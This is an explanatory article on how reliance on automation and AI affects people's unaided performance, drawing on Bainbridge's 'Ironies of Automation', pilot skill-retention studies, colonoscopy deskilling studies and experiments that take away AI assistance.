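# How Dependence on AI Affects Decisions in Emergencies and Unfamiliar Situations

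## What it means to be unable to reason without AI

People in many lines of work now use AI systems for part of their thinking. Programmers ask a language model (software that produces text or code on request) to write part of a program, then review it. Doctors look for growths in the bowel with software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In AI assistance, the machine supplies advice, an answer or an action, and the person stays responsible for the result. Unassisted performance is how well a person does the task when the AI or other automation is unavailable. People who work with assistance every day rarely find out how well they would do without it, and when they do, it may be during an emergency.

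AI assistance is a recent form of automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four classes of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does. After a software outage, a system that only collects the error logs has a low degree of automation, while one that also infers the cause, picks a repair and installs it has a high degree.

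A fallback is the person, procedure or second system that takes over when the first one fails, and very often it is a person. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Google, where AI generates about three-quarters of new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. If the AI stops working, an engineer has to write the code unaided.

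### Bainbridge's argument about takeover

Whether someone can do that after a long spell of approving a machine's work is an older question than AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge asked it about process plants, where computers had taken over keeping an industrial process steady. Strauch recounts, in a 2017 tribute of the same title, that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station led managers, designers and regulators to call for eliminating human error by removing human operators. Bainbridge thought nobody would really get rid of the operators.

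She reasons that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator must still monitor the automatic system and, when it stops working properly, take over or call someone more experienced, who then has the same problem. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what is wrong with it.

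Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The experienced operator has a feel for how much to adjust and when, and disuse damages this part of the skill most. A once-skilled operator who has only been watching may therefore handle the plant like a beginner. When the readings swing, he also has to work out whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last correction, a problem that a practised operator largely avoids. Each further correction adds to his workload.

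Usable knowledge also fades, because people find it harder to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that her readers once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. Operators develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so they retain little from a classroom course without practical exercises. They need the knowledge because no manual covers every fault. An operator who meets an unusual one has to devise a strategy, and can base it only on what he knows about the process.

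Even an operator who has kept all his skill lacks a picture of the current state of the process when he takes over. Someone who controls a process by hand has already predicted what it will do and decided what he will do next, which takes time. Bainbridge writes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get the feel of the process. An operator who has to take over quickly doesn't have that time, so he acts on minimum information.

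An operator usually has to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that he should then be more skilled and less loaded than average, but automation has made him less skilled and the fault has given him more to do. Frequent alarms at least keep operators thinking about the plant. Better automation makes the problem worse in one respect, because takeovers become rarer and operators get less practice at them. For that reason, she expected the most successful automatic systems to need the most investment in training people.

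Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and she also passed on a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If that is right, an automated system's good record in its first years is weak evidence about later years, when the people who learned the work by hand have retired. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a similar claim about AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. They argue that people who use agents on unfamiliar work may never develop the basic skills they would need to take over.

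Bainbridge had evidence for only part of this. She drew on studies of process operators for the contrast between smooth and oscillating control. No experiment in the paper follows an operator from manual work through years of monitoring to a takeover, and she offers no data for the worry about successors. She argues, mostly from general facts about memory and skill, that these factors will combine badly.

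Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, illustrates this problem with accidents. In one, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship carrying 4,454 people entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on its turns to try to silence the alarms. About 17 minutes after engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. When the turns grew sharper, the second mate followed standard practice by disengaging the system and steering by hand, but his corrections made the ship swing more and more widely until it heeled over to 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people.

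The oscillation is just what Bainbridge described. But the mate did not know what settings his superiors had entered. The investigators listed those settings among the contributing causes, along with the officers' failure to steady the ship before they left and poor training in the navigation system. Strauch reports nothing to suggest that the mate's steering skill had declined, so the case supports the claim about the missing picture well but hardly supports the claim about fading skill. Strauch also chose his accidents because they illustrate Bainbridge's points, so they cannot show how often a takeover goes wrong.

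The argument applies to some uses of AI more than others. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract isn't controlling a process that could become unstable, and can usually wait a day before deciding. Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An engineer supervising an AI agent as it changes a live computer system is in a situation much more like a control-room operator's.

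### Drop on removal and loss from dependence

Bainbridge's operator performs worse than the machine he replaces, and also worse than he would have done had he kept working by hand. "He depends on the machine" could mean either. Three quantities keep the two apart:

- *a* is a user's performance with working AI.
- *d* is the performance of the same habitual user without it.
- *u* is the unassisted performance of a comparable person who kept practising.

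All three have to refer to the same task and the same scale, say the share of cases that the person handles correctly. The drop on removal is *a* − *d*. The loss from dependence is *u* − *d*. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| Case | *a* | *u* | *d* | Drop on removal | Loss from dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User still in practice | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |
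| User out of practice | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| User still in practice, better AI | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0 |

The user who is still in practice does 0.15 worse when the AI is removed because the AI was better than she is, not because using it reduced her ability. The user who is out of practice loses the same 0.15, plus another 0.30 because her own ability has declined. In general, *a* − *d* = (*a* − *u*) + (*u* − *d*), so the drop is the tool's advantage over a practised person plus the person's loss of ability. In the third row, the drop grows from 0.15 to 0.19 although the person's ability is unchanged, which is easy to mistake for lost skill. As AI systems get better, drops on removal will get larger even if everyone keeps every skill they have.

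Good results with the AI do not reveal *d*. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game scored in discs, in some rounds with AI help and in others without. Across 97 of them, assisted and unassisted scores correlated at −0.307, so people who did better with help tended to do somewhat worse alone. Weaker players may simply have relied on the AI more. On average, players who had used a standard AI did about as well alone as a comparison group, with a difference of 0.25 discs per game in their favour (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). That looks like the first row of the table, where the AI helps while it is available and leaves no measurable loss afterwards, but one experiment with a game cannot show what years of use would do.

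*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how far *a* and *d* could differ in principle. In its mathematical model, an organisation has an automatic error checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its human reviewers in practice. With the most informative checker, the organisation keeps up no routine practice, and it catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works but 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, it catches 86.8 percent while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and were not measured in any real organisation. The model does show that a high *a* and a low *d* can occur together without anyone being lazy or short-sighted, because the managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it as the cheaper option.

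*u* is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both relying on AI for a year and not relying on it. Random assignment is the cleanest way around this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly gave some of 354 people an AI helper for a set of fraction problems, took it away without warning, and compared their later answers with those of a control group. This compares *d* with *u* after a very short exposure. Most longer studies have to rely on weaker comparisons. For example, when endoscopists' unassisted detection rate for growths fell after their clinics introduced AI, the earlier rate was used as the estimate of *u*. Gan and Gan point out that this comparison cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

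*Offloading Score* (2026) uses the counterfactual differently, to measure reliance. The method estimates how many steps an average user would have needed without the tool (*m*), counts the steps in the actual assisted workflow (*n*), and takes (*m* − *n*)/*m* as the share of effort offloaded. If a job would have taken ten steps without the tool and took four with it, the score is 0.6. The score measures how much work has moved to the machine, and a user can score 0.6 even if *d* equals *u*.

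The everyday word "dependence" is closer to that score than to *u* − *d*. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean integrating a useful tool into routine work, which the paper does not treat as inherently a problem. It distinguishes dependence from overreliance (more trust than the system deserves) and addiction (compulsive use despite harm). Most of the 119 software practitioners surveyed described dependence in this harmless sense, and many said they still checked the output. The survey recorded how people experience their use but did not measure what they can do alone, so it leaves open whether their *d* has fallen.

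Incapacity means falling below what the emergency requires, which is a separate number from *d* and *u*. Take the user who is out of practice, with *d* = 0.50 and *u* = 0.80. If the situation requires 0.40, she copes. If it requires 0.70, she fails where a practised person would have managed, and it is fair to blame dependence. If it requires 0.90, the practised person fails too. Only the working AI would have been good enough, and the problem is that nobody arranged an adequate fallback. So dependence accounts for the failure only when the requirement is above *d* and no higher than *u*. An emergency also lowers both *d* and *u*, because people decide worse when they have little time and a poor grasp of what is going on, so a value of *d* measured in a calm test is probably too high.

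### Glasses, a calculator and a novice

A short-sighted man reads road signs well with glasses and hardly at all without them. The drop on removal is enormous. But years of going without glasses would not have improved his eyes, so *u* is as low as *d* and the loss from dependence is zero. He is nonetheless incapable of driving home if he breaks them. This seems like the right verdict. It also separates two kinds of precaution, because practice would do nothing for him and a spare pair in the glove compartment would do everything. (Philosophers who count a constantly available tool as part of the mind would object to calling him "unaided" without it, rather than simply damaged.)

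The engineer with a calculator is a harder case because the answer depends on what counts as the task. If the task is long division by hand, she has probably lost some ability, because a colleague who still did it on paper would be faster and make fewer mistakes. If the task is deciding whether a beam will hold, she may have lost almost nothing, provided she can still set up the problem and notice when an answer is ten times too large. Claims about loss from dependence therefore mean little without a specified task. In an emergency, the relevant task is whatever the situation requires, and she might struggle on a site with no power if it required a lot of exact arithmetic.

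*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts language models with calculators. It argues that losing speed at mental arithmetic is less concerning because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models could weaken several connected abilities at once, such as critical reasoning, writing and judgment, and they are not reliable enough across those areas to provide the safety net that a calculator does. More reliable models would make the loss of these abilities matter less often, but they would not make the loss smaller, so the concern about breadth would remain. An engineer who has stopped doing sums can still use her judgment to catch an error, but it is less clear what she could fall back on if she had handed over her judgment. Whether language models actually cause such broad losses is an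 empirical question that the calculator comparison cannot settle.

A novice who could never do the task alone performs at 0.95 with AI and 0.10 without it. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), a paper on a questionnaire, describes instrumental dependence as needing a language model for tasks that users could previously complete independently. By that definition the novice is not dependent, since he has no previous ability to lose. The definition fits skill decay, the fading of a skill once learned, but it excludes the people Bainbridge was worried about, the successors who never worked by hand.

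The definition of *u* can cover the novice if "a comparable person who kept practising" means, for a beginner, a similar beginner who spent the same period learning the task without AI. If that person would have reached 0.70, the novice's loss is 0.60, all of it skill he never learned. But the comparison only makes sense where the learning would have happened. A villager who asks a chatbot about a sick child because there is no doctor within a day's travel would not otherwise have gone to medical school. Her *u* is as low as her *d*, so the AI has not made her less able to cope alone. The junior programmer whose employer would once have trained him does have a loss, even if he and the villager get identical scores on the day the AI goes down.

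### Absent, wrong or out of its range

When AI fails, what a person needs depends a good deal on how it fails. Singh and colleagues list three cases where an engineer has to step in: the assistant is unavailable, its code is wrong or insecure, or the request falls outside the model's training data.

An absent AI is the easiest case to recognise. The service or network is down, and the person must immediately perform at *d*. They do worse if their skills have decayed or were never learned. If the machine was running a process, they may also be out of the loop, meaning that they had stopped following the process because the machine was running it. They must then return to manual control (take the task back) without situation awareness, that is, without knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An abrupt stop adds surprise. Unnoticed machine error is the only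 mechanism that plays no part, since there is no output left to believe.

When an AI is wrong and gives no sign of it, the person does not take over. She carries on as usual, and her *d* matters only if something makes her suspicious. The relevant mechanisms are complacency, which is checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants, and automation bias, which is following the machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence. Skill still matters, because doubting a bad answer takes some knowledge of what a good one looks like. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer who defers to the aid from one whose competence has deteriorated, although both may let the same error through. Bainbridge advised engineers that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Language models do badly by this standard, since a false answer can be as fluent as a true one.

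A situation outside what the AI handles well can lead to either of those. The software may stop and return the problem to the user, or it may keep producing output that is no longer any good. A high *a* does not prevent this, because it averages over mostly ordinary cases. Suppose an AI that gets 95 percent right overall gets 30 percent right on some rare type of case. Then even the out-of-practice user, at 0.50, would do better to ignore it, if she could recognize such a case. Most of the harm in these situations comes from surprise, novelty and working knowledge too thin for a person to invent a strategy. Experts may struggle too, because someone who kept practising has not met this situation either. In that case *u* may fall nearly as far as *d*, and dependence may explain very little of a disaster.

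Real failures do not always fit into one category. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a fault in this way by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. When the autopilot reached the limit of its range, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots did not immediately understand what was happening, and they recovered only after the forces on the aircraft pulled out the landing gear, which slowed the plane. The investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments and suggested that the accident would probably not have happened if he had disconnected the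 autopilot and flown by hand as soon as the engine lost thrust.

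## How learned skills fade when a machine does the work

Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch a process lose the ability to run it. Researchers can test the part about skill decay fairly directly by stopping trained people from practising and testing them later. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them from flying altogether and tested them four months later, as Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*.

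The pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) held up surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly. But the pilots had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something was abnormal.

A likely reason is that people retrieve the two kinds of skill differently. A pilot who sees on an instrument that the wings have tilted can correct them and see right away whether it worked. He has also done this so often that he no longer has to recall anything deliberately. But he has to remember at the right moment, with nothing on the panel to remind him, that he will soon reach the next radio beacon and should retune. That is harder after months without practice. The memory may not be gone, since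 people usually relearn a forgotten procedure faster than they first learned it, but that doesn't help much if he needs the procedure within thirty seconds.

This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skill to fade too. But four months is a short time, and her operators might watch for years. The division may also be less clear than it sounds. Casner and colleagues support it by citing, among other works, a 2011 paper on anaesthesia. According to its title, complex procedural skills last at least a year after a single simulator session.

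Mengelkoch's pilots did not fly at all, whereas airline pilots fly constantly but let machines do most of the work. Many airlines let them practice by switching the automation off now and then, and standard procedure requires them to check each step it takes. If checking also works as practice, their cognitive skills should survive, but if they "set it and forget it", those skills should fade much as they did for Mengelkoch's pilots in 1971.

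### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, including 623 in the previous year. They had spent 73 percent of their total hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from point to point. An accomplice working with the researchers sat in the other seat and carried out any task the pilot delegated but gave no advice.

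The researchers tested hand flying at three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot moved the controls. At the middle level, the pilot moved them but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movement to make. At the lowest, the pilot had neither and flew from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data. All 16 pilots said they had practised raw-data flying a good deal in their initial training. Eleven at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two at least sometimes turned off the flight director as well.

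Pilots missed an assignment if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude. During arrival in the airport's area, they missed 8 percent of speed assignments with the autopilot, 23 percent with the flight director and 15 percent on raw data. For altitude, the figures were 2, 10 and 10 percent. These differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers suspected that some errors came from the system that controls engine power, or from pilots misunderstanding it. On the approach to landing, pilots flying on raw data missed 3 of 48 speed assignments and no altitude assignments. The few times they left the radio beams that lead to the runway, they quickly noticed and broke off the landing.

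The pilots did worse in the missed approach, when a pilot gives up on landing and climbs away. On raw data they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments (38 percent), against 2 of 32 with the flight director. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the counts in its table are clear.) Casner and colleagues describe the hand-eye skills as largely intact, which seems fair for the arrival and the approach but less so for the missed approach, the busiest of the three phases and the most like an emergency.

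For the navigation test, the pilots had to do without the flight management computer and use an older system of radio beacons on the ground. None of them had been practising with it. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon, fifteen could fly to it, and nobody missed an assigned speed. The trouble started when they had to keep their place in the procedure:

- Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude that they had read from the chart and spoken aloud. The missed altitudes were off by 4,686 feet on average.
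- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven were at least two nautical miles out in locating the point where they had to abandon the landing.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. The more serious errors came when pilots stopped doing what the flight management computer normally does for them: consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next. Forgotten equipment procedures can't have been the main problem, since nearly all the pilots could operate the old radios.

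In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then caused three failures. They made the pilot's altimeter lag and his heading indicator read incorrectly, while the other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit kept working. Then they blocked the air-pressure system that feeds the airspeed indicators, so all of them were wrong.

| What the pilots did | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
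| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remarked that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Got into trouble | 75% left their altitude | 38% left their heading | 94% came close to a stall |

Almost all the pilots noticed each problem, but they often got into trouble anyway. All five who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. With false airspeed readings, 15 of 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are about to lose lift. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times before they solved the problem, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with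 puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better, perhaps because the training covers a few familiar failures but not how to handle unfamiliar ones in general.

### Wandering thoughts and a missing baseline

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 percent with the flight director and 7 percent on raw data. Mind wandering did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors, but it correlated at 0.56 with navigation errors and at 0.76 with the number of stall warnings a pilot set off. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose skills they would otherwise have kept.

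That is plausible, but with only 16 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the link could be weak or very strong. The direction is also uncertain. The researchers measured mind-wandering on the day of the test, so pilots who were tired or bored that day might have daydreamed more and made more errors without losing any skill.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger limitation. The 16 pilots were paid volunteers, and the study neither tested them earlier nor compared them with pilots who had never relied on automation. It therefore measured what habitual users can do alone (*d*) but not what they could have done had they kept practising (*u*). Perhaps most pilots, even well-practised ones, would come close to a stall when every airspeed reading is false. The comparison between skills has the same weakness, because following a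 speed assignment and finding a missed approach point by radio beacon may never have been equally easy. The navigation result is the most convincing of the three, because setting a course printed on the chart is basic work for an instrument pilot and all 16 said they had once practised this kind of navigation a great deal.

The researchers in the 1971 experiment had a baseline because they knew the pilots had been proficient four months earlier, but those pilots had no automation to supervise. Both studies found that cognitive skills were the more fragile kind, and because the studies have different weaknesses, their shared finding is stronger evidence than either result alone. Neither study establishes how many of the errors in the 2014 study came from relying on automation.

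### The Polish colonoscopy study

A study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, included an earlier measurement of the same doctors. Doctors use the procedure to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of how well doctors perform colonoscopies. Patients of doctors with higher rates get bowel cancer less often.

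In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI detection software for colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations in the roughly three months before the software was introduced (795 patients) with those in the roughly three months after (648 patients). The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

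Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these are too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change.

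The study was observational, with no random assignment to AI and no comparison group of doctors working without it over the same winter, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to check this, but the researchers had none.

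The patients changed too. More of them were men and more were sedated, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that both changes should have raised the detection rate. The patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could only partly adjust for the kind of case because they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation and longer time trends as other possible explanations.

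Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of the examinations they did with AI in the second period. That was higher than their unaided rate at the time but lower than the 28.4 percent rate from before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials overstate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided comparison group have got worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would produce the same pattern by lowering the rate both with AI and without it, which is a further reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill.

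The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell most. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it explains the overall fall less well, since nothing suggests that the four centres entered the study because their autumn results had been unusually good.

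### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether the doctors had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues also propose an explanation closer to changed habits than to forgetting. They suggest that people who rely on decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it.

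Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors with a reliable tool might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if institutions don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. The unchanged rate of advanced adenomas weakly supports this explanation. A patient whose adenoma is missed on a day without AI is no better off if the doctor has changed habits rather than lost the skill, but the remedy differs. A reminder might be enough to correct changed habits, while a lost skill needs practice.

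In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also accepted another letter's point that the loss could be larger than they had measured, because their detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot than ordinary adenomas.

### Later colonoscopy studies

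Nobody has published a clear replication. The closest attempt is a Norwegian study that Mori also worked on. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, that share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced ones, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

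This is weaker evidence against skill decay than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95 percent interval from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so a real loss is not excluded. The AI also did not measurably help the experienced doctors. If they mostly ignored it, they kept practising, and taking it away would not show what happens to people who rely on it. The AI did help the inexperienced doctors, but they gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

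Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. This might be true, but the Norwegian doctors also got unaided practice during the last phase, about 174 examinations for each experienced doctor. An average over all of those examinations could hide poor performance in the first week. Someone who loses their AI in an emergency has to perform on the first unaided case, and neither study measured that separately.

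A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. Its doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI during the same period, but their unaided detection did not decline over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, reports that the study compared more than 4,700 matched cases and that doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25 percent even improved when working without AI, while weaker detectors stayed about the same. The Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists, although the editorial describes its drop as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The Japanese study took place at a single centre, and its research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026),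 Okumura's team say that they found no evidence of deskilling, but that studies of the question differ too much in length, population and method for a definite conclusion.

A US study also provides some evidence on the Polish researchers' suspicion that AI looks better than it is because doctors in the comparison groups have become less skilled. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes the study, which covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities. AI devices went to 42 randomly selected facilities, and 97 others served as controls. Detection was higher with AI. If doctors at the control facilities had no AI, it cannot have worn down their skill, so at least part of AI's benefit is real. The comparison does not show how the doctors with AI would have done without it.

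### Which skills fade

The evidence is strongest that people forget procedures they must recall without a prompt. Pilots forgot them after four months without flying, and airline pilots who no longer navigated by radio beacon made basic errors when they had to. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system (not AI) for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults probably fades too, but the evidence is weaker, because the 747 pilots' difficulties may have had more to do with how hard the faults were.

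Thoroughly learned manual control lasts much better, at least in routine flying. Casner and colleagues warn that this holds only for pilots who first mastered it, so it may not be true of a generation that trains with less hand flying. The drop in visual detection seen in Poland is a reason to run a proper trial, though the later studies leave its likely result uncertain.

People worry most that language models will weaken general reasoning and judgment, but it is still only an assumption that these abilities fade in people who already had them. Experiments that take a chatbot away after a few minutes or hours of use cannot test this, because a long-established skill does not decay that quickly. Much of what people now hand to language models, such as remembering how a procedure goes, keeping track of a long task or working out why something broke, is closer to the skills that faded in pilots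 than to moving a control column, so by analogy it should be vulnerable. To test this, researchers would have to measure experienced programmers or lawyers before they adopt AI and again without it several years later, alongside colleagues who never adopted it.

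## What happens to learning and effort when AI gives the answers

A trainee who lets an AI do all the exercises may never acquire the skill, which is different from losing it through disuse. Without the AI, he might do no better than an expert who is out of practice, but the expert will probably relearn quickly, while the trainee has to start from the beginning. Other people know how to do the task but stop trying when the AI is gone, because the work suddenly feels slow or not worth the effort.

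All of these people would have a low *d*, so a single test without AI cannot distinguish lost skill, unformed skill and reduced persistence. An earlier test would identify the expert, who would have passed it. Rewarding correct answers, or testing again the next day, might restore the score of someone who had merely stopped trying, but would do little for the trainee. Short experiments with language models can show unformed skill and reduced persistence, but few clearly separate the two.

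### Three experiments that took the AI away

The fraction experiment with 354 people was the first of three in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, who recruited all the participants online. In each experiment, one group had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar until the last three problems, which served as the test. A control group did the same problems alone. The researchers had mentioned in the instructions that the chatbot would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and immediately get the correct answer. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

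The table gives the average share of the three test problems that each group solved or skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved, AI | Solved, control | Skipped, AI | Skipped, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: fractions | 185, 120 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2: fractions | 308, 277 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3: reading | 85, 83 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

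The first experiment had the largest gap, but also a serious flaw. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But anyone with the chatbot could get three right answers without knowing any fractions. These rules removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group. This could account for the whole gap. If everyone dropped would have failed all three test problems, putting them back would bring both groups to about 0.55.

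Liu and colleagues noted this problem and corrected it in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems alone. The researchers then dropped people who solved none of them or failed an attention check, about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems and removed it before the test, in case the change on the screen had discouraged people in the AI group. The AI group still solved fewer test problems (P = 0.019), but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.24). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group also solved fewer test problems (0.78 against 0.85).

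The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Both gaps were significant here. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

These results are good evidence that people solve fewer problems just after losing an AI helper, and weaker evidence that they give up more often. The two measures overlap because a skipped problem is also an unsolved one. Extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in solve rates (9 of 17 percentage points in the first experiment, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the third), and the rest came from wrong answers.

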